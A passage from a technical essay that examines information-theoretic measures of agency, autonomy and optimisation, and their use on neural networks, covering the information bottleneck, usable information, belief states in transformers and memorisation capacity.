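| Keeps one random bit, unrelated to its surroundings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
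| Alternates in step with its surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes the exclusive-or of itself and an outside coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies an outside coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both measures are right about the first and last systems. The second system could be a flower that opens and closes with the daylight, or a timer that switches the lights in a room on and off. A* is misleading for the flower and A is misleading for the timer. To choose between them, we have to know whether the system or its environment is in control, which is a large part of what people want to learn from a measure of autonomy. The third system could be a light switch that a stranger flips whenever a coin lands heads. Few people would call the switch autonomous, but its A is 1 bit.

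A* − A equals redundancy minus synergy, so synergy between a system and its environment lowers it. For the exclusive-or, it is −1 bit. In their 2014 paper, Krakauer and colleagues mistakenly expect the difference to be high when the system and environment act synergistically, as in a colony. They note earlier in the paper that A* can be smaller than A in such cases.

A hard disk filled with random data and left in a drawer would have a very high A*. For a terabyte disk it would be 8 trillion bits, and an unread copy would have the same value. This example fits the close relationship between autonomy and memory that Bertschinger (2009) reports in *Autonomy*. Krakauer and colleagues say that an individual also needs some way to correct errors and preserve itself, and that this separates living things from merely physical ones. Their formulas don't include this requirement, so they measure persistence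 whether or not the system does anything to maintain itself.

#### Searching for the boundary

Finding an individual requires comparing different ways of dividing the world into a system and an environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, more than a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues propose starting with a small system and adding variables until A* stops rising. But a cat and a stone together preserve more information than the cat alone, so this rule would count the stone as part of the individual. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest checking that non-closure falls as the system grows, which would exclude the stone.

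*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. This is closer to the ordinary idea of an individual, but it requires an adjustment for size, because A* alone cannot fall when the system grows.

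### Optimisation power

None of these measures mentions a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the study of AI alignment, proposed one in 2008 that does. Rank all possible outcomes from best to worst, and find the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent reached, if the agent had not been trying. Then

optimisation power = log₂ [1 / P(an outcome at least as good)]

An outcome in the top 1/1024 has 10 bits of optimisation power. For example, suppose a friend drives you to an airport through ten junctions, with two possible turnings at each, and takes the single fastest of the 1,024 routes. Your friend's route scores 10 bits, and you could predict the result even if you couldn't predict any of the turnings.

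The probabilities have to come from a baseline. Counting outcomes can't supply one, because the score would then depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. If "light on" and "light off" are the only outcomes and are equally likely, switching the light on scores 1 bit. If we split "light off" into 1,023 outcomes according to where the dust has settled, and treat all 1,024 outcomes as equally likely, switching the light on scores 10 bits.

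Abram Demski's essay *Meaning and Agency*, quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, raises a deeper difficulty. In the airport example, the baseline is a friend who turns at random. But you expect your friend to reach the airport, so by your own probabilities the result is unremarkable. To get the baseline, you have to forget that the driver is an agent while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need to detect the agent first. If he is right, we can use optimisation power to check whether something we have already singled out is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

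Luck can also produce a high score. Someone who buys one of 1,024 lottery tickets and wins scores 10 bits. Averaging doesn't entirely solve this, because someone who changes nothing still gets a positive average score. With equally likely outcomes and no ties, that average is 0.72 bits for three outcomes and approaches 1.44 bits as the number of outcomes grows.

#### Which requirements conflict

In August 2023, the LessWrong post *Optimisation Measures* asked whether some better measure could do for utility what Shannon's did for probability. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so it records how much better one outcome is than another as well as their order. The post compares the probabilities of outcomes under some default with those that result from an action, and lists six formal requirements:

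- small changes in the inputs should change the score only slightly
- multiplying all utilities by a positive number should not affect it
- adding a constant to all utilities should not affect it
- the score should be zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged
- an action with higher expected utility should have a higher score
- the score of a random mixture of two actions should be the average of their scores

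Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the second, third and last of these, but it violates the fifth. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome, with equal probability, has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

The six requirements are compatible, but the post proves that any measure satisfying them all is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and multiplied by some positive factor. This result conflicts with an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be interesting, meaning that it leads to insights that are hard to get from utility functions directly. A cleverly chosen factor might still make the measure interesting, but this seems unlikely.

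Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, suggested giving up the last formal requirement. His measure is the smallest change to the default that would produce a result at least as good:

min D(default‖p′), over all distributions p′ at least as good as what the agent achieved

An agent who turns an even chance of winning into a 90 per cent chance scores 0.74 bits. An agent who makes the win certain gets an infinite score, because D(P‖Q) is infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. For example, anybody who can reliably work a light switch would have infinite optimisation power over the light. The post nevertheless identifies nothing obviously strange about this measure.

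One reader questioned the requirement to follow expected utility. If you want money, and a menial job pays more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, then the job is better, but it is hard to see why it should involve more optimisation. The reply distinguished how difficult an outcome is to achieve from how desirable it is. Yudkowsky's measure mixes the two, since it uses desirability to rank outcomes and rarity to score them. The post allows that utility functions may already be the true name of optimisation, with no further quantity to find.

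### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal explains behaviour, rather than how good the results are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that something has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it as if it does helps us predict it.

For a single choice among n actions, one assumes that the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility but may choose imperfectly. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve a given expected utility, one uses the most random, hence the name *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. This gives

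P(action) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β sets how consistently the agent picks the better action. The score compares this prediction with a blind guess, using whichever β fits best:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of log₂ [P(action) / (1/n)]

In the hall with four doors, this score distinguishes two agents that effective empowerment could not. For the goal of following instructions, the obedient agent scores 2 bits and the agent that picks a door at random scores 0. An agent that obeys 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other doors at random, scores 0.64 bits. An expert who always makes the best move, and who had zero effective empowerment, also gets a high score.

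The difficulty returns when nobody knows the goal. One can try many utility functions and keep the one that scores best, but if any utility function is allowed, every predictable machine will score well. A music box that can play eight notes, for example, scores 3 bits per note if its goal is taken to be playing its own tune. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which goals are plausible. The measure then captures goal pursuit better than optimisation power does, because a single lucky result raises it only a little. The next two proposals, both from 2026, are attempts to avoid specifying goals altogether.

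### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose to measure how tightly successive states of an interaction determine each other:

P = I(S;S′) / [H(S) + H(S′)]

They call this *bi-predictability*. It is 0 for coin tosses. Mutual information can't exceed either entropy, so P can't exceed 1/2, and a perfect clock reaches this maximum. For an agent that takes an action A, the formula becomes

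P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

Hafez and colleagues argue that agency lowers P, because an agent gives up some predictability for the freedom to act. They found a P of about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which is chaotic but makes no choices, and 0.33 for programs that had learned to make a simulated two-legged animal (HalfCheetah) run.

A simpler explanation is that the second formula has an extra term in the denominator. If the state has the same entropy before and after the action, P can be at most H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)]. When the action has as much entropy as the state, this limit is 1/3, no matter what chooses the action. For example, suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether a lamp is on. The lamp's old state, the toss and the lamp's new state each have 1 bit of entropy, and the toss determines the new state, so P is 1/3, which is nearly the same as for the running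 animal.

Hafez and colleagues do not rely on P alone. They require three things of an agent:

- choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the state does not fully determine the action
- effect: I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action makes a difference to what follows
- asymmetry: H(S′|S,A) and H(S,A|S′) differ

The coin-tossing machine satisfies all three conditions, while an expert who always makes the same move in the same position fails the first. The third condition adds little, because the asymmetry it refers to equals H(S′) − H(S,A). If the entropy of the states stays the same over time, this is 0 when there are no actions and −H(A|S), the amount of choice with a minus sign, when there are. Hafez and colleagues present the pendulum's near-zero asymmetry as a confirmed prediction, but any process with steady statistics and no actions would have given the same result.

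Their measurements may be more useful for detecting faults. In 168 trials, they disturbed the running animal, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. An alarm based on P, the asymmetry and the two conditional entropies detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while one based on the reward detected 44 per cent. The combined alarm typically took 42 time windows to go off, compared with 184 for the reward alarm. Combining four signals gives an alarm more chances to go off, but an alarm based on P alone was also faster than the reward alarm, at 74 windows. So bi-predictability appears to measure how well an agent's connection to its surroundings is working, which is useful once something has been identified as an agent.

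### Five features of intentional action

In *The structure of intentional action* (2026), Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose five numbers rather than one, based on features taken from neuroscience. They want to recognise intentional actions from behaviour alone, without assuming anything about goals or mental states.

| Feature | What they measure | Expected value for intentional action |
|---|---|---|
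| Conflict | uncertainty about the next action, given current events | high |
| Cognitive control | how much less likely particular events made the action, in total | above zero |
| Memory | mutual information between past actions and the next | high |
| Endogeny | information that any single event gives about the next action, once one knows the previous action | close to zero |
| Complexity | information about the next action that events give only in combination | high |

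Cognitive control is perhaps the least obvious feature. Suppose people walking to work keep walking at a given moment 95 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of the time if there is a $20 bill on the pavement. Someone who sees the bill and keeps walking has done something the bill made less likely, and scores log₂(0.95/0.40), or 1.25 bits. Pandžić and colleagues interpret this as resistance to distraction.

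This feature is in tension with endogeny. If no single event gives much information about the action, no single event can usually have made it much less likely. Control must then come from rare events, like the bill, or from the sum of many small effects, which depends on how many events the observer records.

Pandžić and colleagues say that no feature is enough by itself, and give the example of a person who picks an action by throwing a die, which produces plenty of conflict but no intention. The five together are not enough either, because a fountain with two jets can have them all without having any intention. Suppose one jet turns on and off in alternate minutes, and the other is on whenever the last two tosses of a coin differ (their exclusive-or). If the coin is fair, the fountain has 2 bits of conflict given the latest toss, 1 bit of memory and 1 bit of complexity. No single toss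 gives any information about what the fountain will do next, which is ideal for endogeny. Only cognitive control is missing, and a slightly biased coin adds some. If the coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, the latest toss still gives only about 0.01 bits about the next setting, but some settings now occur despite a toss that made them less likely.

They have not yet tested the account on real or simulated agents, but they give the scores they expect for four kinds, from random agents to ones that plan with a model of their surroundings. They expect endogeny to be low for the random agent and high for the planner. But the random agent's next action is independent of every event, as their formula for endogeny requires, so the measure doesn't distinguish random actions from ones that originate within the agent.

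They acknowledge most of the limits. The account assumes a boundary between agent and environment, and it deliberately leaves out the purpose of an action. It describes the pattern that deliberate action might leave in a record of behaviour, but the fountain leaves the same pattern without trying to do anything.

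## Applying the measures to neural networks

Neural networks are convenient to measure because researchers can record every activation and repeat any run exactly. But a trained network is normally a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same activations. Its neurons are arranged in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Let X be the input to the network and T the output of one layer. If X has finitely many possible values and no two give exactly the same T, then the mutual information I(X;T) equals the entropy of X, whatever the network has learned.

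Suppose a neuron has twelve inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It multiplies the first by one ten-millionth, the second by two ten-millionths, and so on, doubling each time, then adds the results. Each of the 4,096 possible input combinations gives a different total, so the mutual information between the inputs and the total is 12 bits. But every total lies between 0 and 0.0005, so all of them may well have the same effect on the next layer as zero.

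If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is usually infinite, as transfer entropy could be. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that many networks can preserve all the information about the input, even when later layers have fewer neurons, by encoding it in very fine differences. An untrained network can do this too. If its layers are all the same size and its neurons use an invertible activation function, a network with random weights is almost certainly invertible. Such a network scores as high on this measure as any trained network could, although most people would say that it scrambles its input.

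### The information-bottleneck dispute

Some researchers nevertheless used I(X;T) to explain how networks learn. Naftali Tishby's *information bottleneck* is a method for finding a representation T that keeps as much information as possible about a target Y, such as the correct label for a picture, and as little as possible about the input X. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that training does this even when it is not an explicit objective. They reported that a small network first gained information about both X and Y, then lost information about X in a second phase. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021), they argued that this compression is why networks generalise well, that is, perform well on unseen examples.

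Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression came from the type of neuron. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh neurons, whose output flattens out at −1 and 1. ReLU neurons output 0 when their total input is negative and otherwise output the total itself, so they flatten out on one side only. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a comparison in which the measured information fell when a network used tanh neurons but kept rising when the same network used ReLU neurons. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell also found compression in networks whose neurons do not flatten out. The amount of compression varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

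Goldfeld and colleagues showed that these experiments could not have measured mutual information. The network in the original experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so with tanh neurons the true value was 12 bits throughout training. Both sides had sorted the activations into bins and calculated the entropy of the bins, which depends on how widely the activations are spread. The spread fell during training because activations for inputs from the same class formed clusters.

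They illustrate this with a single tanh neuron that learns to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. They add a little noise to its output so that the mutual information between input and output can change. If the four inputs are equally likely, the mutual information starts at 0, because the untrained neuron gives the same output for all of them, and rises to nearly 2 bits as the outputs move apart. Then the outputs for the three inputs in the same class bunch together near −1, first two of them and then the third, and the mutual information falls to about 1.5 bits and then to 0.81. Without noise, it would have stayed at 2 bits from the moment the outputs separated. With more noise, the three inputs would never have been distinguishable, and the mutual information would only have risen. Whether an experimenter finds compression in the same neuron therefore depends on the noise.

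Clustering was also a poor guide to generalisation. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the original network with a little noise, it showed compression and classified 97 per cent of new examples correctly. When they restricted the weights in a way that prevented clustering, it showed almost no compression and classified 98 per cent correctly. In the unrestricted network, the error on new examples eventually began to rise while two layers were still compressing. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) adds that in 2020 Shwartz-Ziv himself, working with Alemi, found no compression phase in ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

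### Noise, rounding and unknown weights

In 2025 Dalcy, whose notes had suggested that information measures might be true names, asked LessWrong readers how information theory could seem useful when its measures degenerate in neural networks. Dalcy found the existing repairs ad hoc. Each makes the mutual information finite and variable but also changes what it measures.

Adding noise to the activations makes the mutual information measure, roughly, how many groups of inputs one could tell apart despite the noise. Its value depends on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's final output unchanged, but if the noise stays the same size, this can add up to 1 bit per neuron to the mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by including the noise while the network trains and runs, so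 any distinction the network needs must be larger than the noise. A moderate amount of noise does little harm. Their network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors in 10,000 images without noise, about 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

The noise has to be part of the network for another reason. Dalcy considered adding it only when reading off a layer, and noticed that the measured information would then not reflect a loss at each step. It can even rise from one layer to the next. For example, the neuron whose outputs all lie between 0 and 0.0005 might feed a layer that multiplies them by ten million. With noise of 0.01 at each reading, the first layer would seem to have almost no information about the input, while the second would seem to have nearly all 12 bits.

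Rounding has much the same effect as noise. Rounded to three decimal places, all the neuron's outputs are 0.000, and the mutual information drops from 12 bits to 0. Dalcy at first objected that rounding confuses information with geometry, since it measures how closely the activations cluster. One reader replied that the geometry may be what matters, because features that a network squeezes together are harder for later layers to use, even when the squeezing is reversible. Dalcy came to think that rounding captures something real, though the bin size remains arbitrary. It may capture very little in large layers. Goldfeld and colleagues found that even with two bins per neuron, almost every digit image had its own combination of bins in every layer, so the entropy stayed close to its maximum throughout training.

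A third repair treats the weights as unknown. The mutual information I(X;T) then measures how much somebody who sees the activations T, but does not know the weights W, could learn about the input X. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input by a weight, where each is −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally likely. This is equivalent to an exclusive-or, so I(X;T|W) is 1 bit but I(X;T) is 0. Dalcy worried about this kind of problem, because averaging over all the networks that training might have produced can hide a mechanism that works perfectly in the network being studied.

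One compromise from the replies is to average only over weights that are close to the trained ones and perform about as well. In the example, every weight close to 1 is positive, so the sign of the output still reveals the input and the mutual information is 1 bit. This version measures information that survives small, harmless changes to the network. Someone still has to decide how large a change counts as small, and one reader thought it might also be necessary to hold the features under study fixed.

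Another reply questioned whether there was a general problem. It advised asking which two things share the information and what else one already knows. Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they calculate, so the mutual information between the third and eighth tokens of a model's answer, given the prompt and the weights, is neither infinite nor fixed in advance. The measure degenerates for only a few choices, such as the input and a hidden layer when the weights are known. The advice is good, but people need to measure that pair to find out what a particular layer has done with its input.

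### Usable information

Dalcy suspected that the missing concept was how easily something can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already defined a measure of this. One first chooses a class V of predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f gives a probability f[x](y) to every value y after seeing x, and a probability f[∅](y) when it sees nothing. Then

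H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1 / f[x](y))

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1 / f[∅](y))

usable information from X to Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The predictors in V must be able to ignore x, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals the mutual information.

Let X be two fair bits and Y their exclusive-or, and let V contain predictors that turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information is 0 because the best predictor in V gives Y even odds for every input. Suppose we add a neuron that outputs 1 only when both bits are 1. Y equals the sum of the two bits minus twice the neuron's output, so a predictor in V can now use a weighted sum to determine Y. This processing raises the usable information to 1 bit, while the mutual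 information stays the same.

Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, by which processing cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it better by saying that the inequality still holds, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

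Usable information explains what is wrong with the untrained invertible network, which passes on everything but in a form that simple predictors can't use. The measure explicitly depends on the reader, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it "observer-relative". V, the set of allowed predictors, is therefore the same kind of unstated parameter as the attacker in measures of leakage. Dalcy thought linear predictors might be a natural choice but still found them ad hoc. The measure would be dangerous to use for secrecy, since zero usable information protects a secret only from readers in V.

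The units of Y can also distort usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with a fixed spread of error, usable information equals R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by the total variance. Suppose that Y is 100 or −100, depending on a coin toss, and that X reveals which. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the formula gives 10,000 in natural units, or about 14,400 bits, because the best prediction without X is 0, which is always off by 100 and so gives the actual value a very low probability. Usable information is guaranteed not to exceed the mutual information only if V contains a predictor that matches Y's overall frequencies. Otherwise, measuring Y in smaller units could raise the score.

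### What samples can establish

Even when the mutual information is well defined, researchers usually have to estimate it from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can guarantee a large value without assumptions about the data. Consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a figure which, for every possible distribution, is below the true mutual information at least 99 per cent of the time. They show that, whatever the real distribution, the figure will almost always be at most

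2 ln N + 5 natural units

A million samples are therefore enough to certify at most about 47 bits, and each doubling of the sample raises that limit by 2 bits. Certifying 1,000 bits would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guarantee that mutual information is high also guarantees that both entropies are high. Suppose a million samples of X are all different. X might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values, but a repeat would also be unlikely if X had only 10¹⁴ equally likely values, and its entropy would then be about 46.5 bits. The samples can't distinguish these cases, so a valid lower bound on the entropy has to allow for the smaller one.

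This affects a popular method that one reader recommended to Dalcy. The method trains a second network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos show that such an estimate can't safely exceed ln N for N samples, or about 20 bits for a million samples, because an event too rare to appear in the sample could change the answer. They also found an error in a published proof that the method needs only a moderate number of samples.

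The theorem applies only to methods that must work for every distribution, so a method can avoid it by assuming more about the distribution or guaranteeing less. Goldfeld and colleagues can bound the error of their estimates because they know the noise they added. Even so, by their theorem they needed 4 billion samples to get within about 10 per cent for a network whose largest hidden layer had ten neurons. They used 4 million and checked that adding more made no difference. Usable information is easier to estimate, because one only has to find the best predictor in V. Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, although the bound is weak if V is very rich.

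### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics has been more successful at predicting what networks should represent than how many bits they should represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The network receives only the symbols and learns to predict the next one.

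One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who knows these rules but arrives at a random time gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. After seeing a 1, the observer thinks it twice as likely that this was the fixed 1 as that it was the random bit. A second 1 settles the matter, because the random bit and the fixed 1 can't follow each other in that order, and the next symbol has to be 0. In general, if η is the list of probabilities of the hidden states and T(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

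η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

These beliefs contain more than the prediction of the next symbol. After 01, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. After 10, the next symbol is equally uncertain, but this time because the observer doesn't know the position in the cycle. The two beliefs give different predictions for the symbols after that. Once an observer has seen enough symbols, its beliefs correspond to the causal states of the process.

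For three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The main experiment used a process called Mess3, whose beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. According to the post that first announced the result, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the network had four layers and described each position in the text with 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from those 64 numbers, and the predictions reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually as the network trained. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the regression placed every prediction at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

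Mess3 can't show whether the network stores more than its next prediction, because the distances between beliefs closely follow the distances between next-symbol predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore turned to the process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. An observer of this process passes through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-symbol predictions. However, they found the full geometry of the beliefs only by combining the layers, which gives a regression more inputs.

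Keeping these distinctions can help the network predict later symbols, since two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol may give different predictions for a later one. The training objective doesn't mention beliefs, so finding them in the network is the kind of unforced result that the theorem test requires. Causal states also do well on rediscovery. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers, who study how agents learn from rewards, also came to define a system's state by what it predicts.

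A successful regression shows that the beliefs are usable information, in that a linear reader could extract them, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by the formula above, and they cite a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For natural language, the list of probabilities would be far too long for the network to store in full.

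Later work has extended the result. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found that two kinds of network preserve the relations between beliefs even for processes whose models use quantum states or more general ones. This matters because quantum models can need less memory than classical ones. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested large language models that read sequences from hidden Markov models in their prompts. Linear regression again recovered the beliefs, and altering the representation changed the models' next predictions. But the next prediction is a linear function of the belief, so the effect might come only from the part of the representation that encodes that prediction, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also tested only processes with low entropy and distinctive geometry.

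*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why beliefs should have a geometry. The probability of any future is a linear function of the belief, apart from a rescaling, so nearby beliefs must give similar predictions. But distant beliefs can give similar predictions too. When the coin in the box turns over 49 per cent of the time, "heads was up" and "tails was up" are at opposite ends of the range of beliefs, although they predict almost the same future. The distance between two beliefs therefore doesn't measure how much their difference matters for prediction.

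### Information shared across long texts

Language models have also become instruments for measuring text. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, studied the mutual information between the first and second halves of a passage. This is the excess entropy of language, cut off at a finite length. They report that it grows as a power of the length L:

I(first half; second half) ∝ L^β, with β between 0 and 1

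Earlier estimates of the exponent β range from 0.5 to 0.95. For a passage a thousand times as long, a β of 0.5 gives about 32 times as much shared information, and a β of 0.95 gives about 700 times as much. The estimate of 0.5 came from passages of up to 100 characters. The estimate of 0.95 came from compressing millions of tokens, which Chen and colleagues think exaggerates β. A third study found 0.82 for a related quantity, but in its estimates 50 tokens shared more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 include the next 50.

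Chen and colleagues used LLaMA 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, to calculate how probable the second half of a passage is with and without the first half. They estimated the mutual information between the halves as the average difference in surprise (negative log probability). In old books and Wikipedia articles, this estimate followed a power law over thousands of tokens. A second method, which compares real second halves with ones from other passages, gave a consistent result.

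The result is an estimate without a guarantee. It is too high if the model predicts badly without the first half, and too low if the model doesn't fully use the first half when it has it. One such error arises because the model predicts the opening of any text as if it began a sentence, so Chen and colleagues correct the probabilities of the first two tokens. They think both methods probably underestimate β. The measured quantity is the information that this model can use, which is closer to usable information than to mutual information.

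They also warn against measuring only pairs of single tokens. The mutual information between two tokens falls as a power of the distance between them, which led some researchers to infer that language resembles certain physical systems at a critical point. But in such systems in one dimension, the information shared by two blocks grows only logarithmically with block length. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of random sequences that have identical mutual information between pairs but differ in how fast the information between blocks grows. Pairwise measurements miss this difference, just as they miss an exclusive-or relationship.

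Every generator of a process needs a memory of at least E, so the power law implies that a language model's memory has to grow at least as fast as the shared information. A transformer meets this condition because it stores something for every token it has processed. A model with a fixed-size memory must eventually run out of room as the text gets longer, although it might do well on any particular length if the memory is large enough.

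### Bits memorised per parameter

A network's weights store information about its training data as well, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, try to measure how much of it is memorisation. A model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" correctly may have memorised the answer or learned to multiply. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data:

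bits memorised of x = log₂ [max(p(x), p_ref(x)) / p_ref(x)]

Here p is the probability the trained model assigns to the text x, and p_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The formula is the number of bits the trained model saves in describing x beyond what the reference model could save.

To measure capacity, they trained small transformers on random strings of tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. The reference is then exact, because every string is equally likely. As they increased the number of strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. They define capacity as the most a model can memorise over all distributions of training data, so it is a kind of channel capacity, with the data as input and the trained model as output.

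The headline figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from a line fitted to models that store each parameter in 16 bits. Averaging their published table of models gives 3.51 bits instead, with individual models between 2.86 and 3.94. With 32 bits of storage the average rises only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision goes unused. (One caption puts the capacity of a model with 6.86 million parameters at 23.9 MB. That would be 28 bits per parameter, so the unit must be megabits.)

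These models memorised up to about 27 million bits. McAllester and Stratos's theorem rules out certifying anywhere near that much from samples of unknown origin, but Morris and colleagues generated the strings themselves and so knew their entropy exactly. The figure is best read as a lower bound on the information in the weights, since it counts only what can be detected from the model's predictions.

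Other experiments give lower figures.

| What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Invented biographical facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Invented biographical facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Random labels | 0.78 |

The results for biographical facts are Allen-Zhu and Li's, as reported in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Their figure of 2 and the figure of 3.6 come from experiments that measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the second as a refinement of the first. The last row is from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed Morris and colleagues' approach with its own transformers. So 3.6 bits describes one architecture and training method on one type of data, and is not a constant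 of transformers. The definition allows for this variation because it assigns a capacity to the learning procedure.

On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity, then memorise less of each example and start to learn general patterns. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity would be about 29 billion bits. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues predict that, for most modern models, nobody could reliably tell whether an average piece of text was in the training data.

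An average can hide a serious leak, as it did in Smith's all-or-nothing program. The same total of 29 billion bits could arise if the model had memorised nearly 10 billion tokens in full, at 3 bits each, and nothing about the rest. The measured amount of memorisation also depends on the reference model, which for text is a larger model trained on more data. If the reference model has memorised somebody's address, it gives that address a high probability. A smaller model that can recite the address would score close to zero for memorisation, and its knowledge would count as generalisation.
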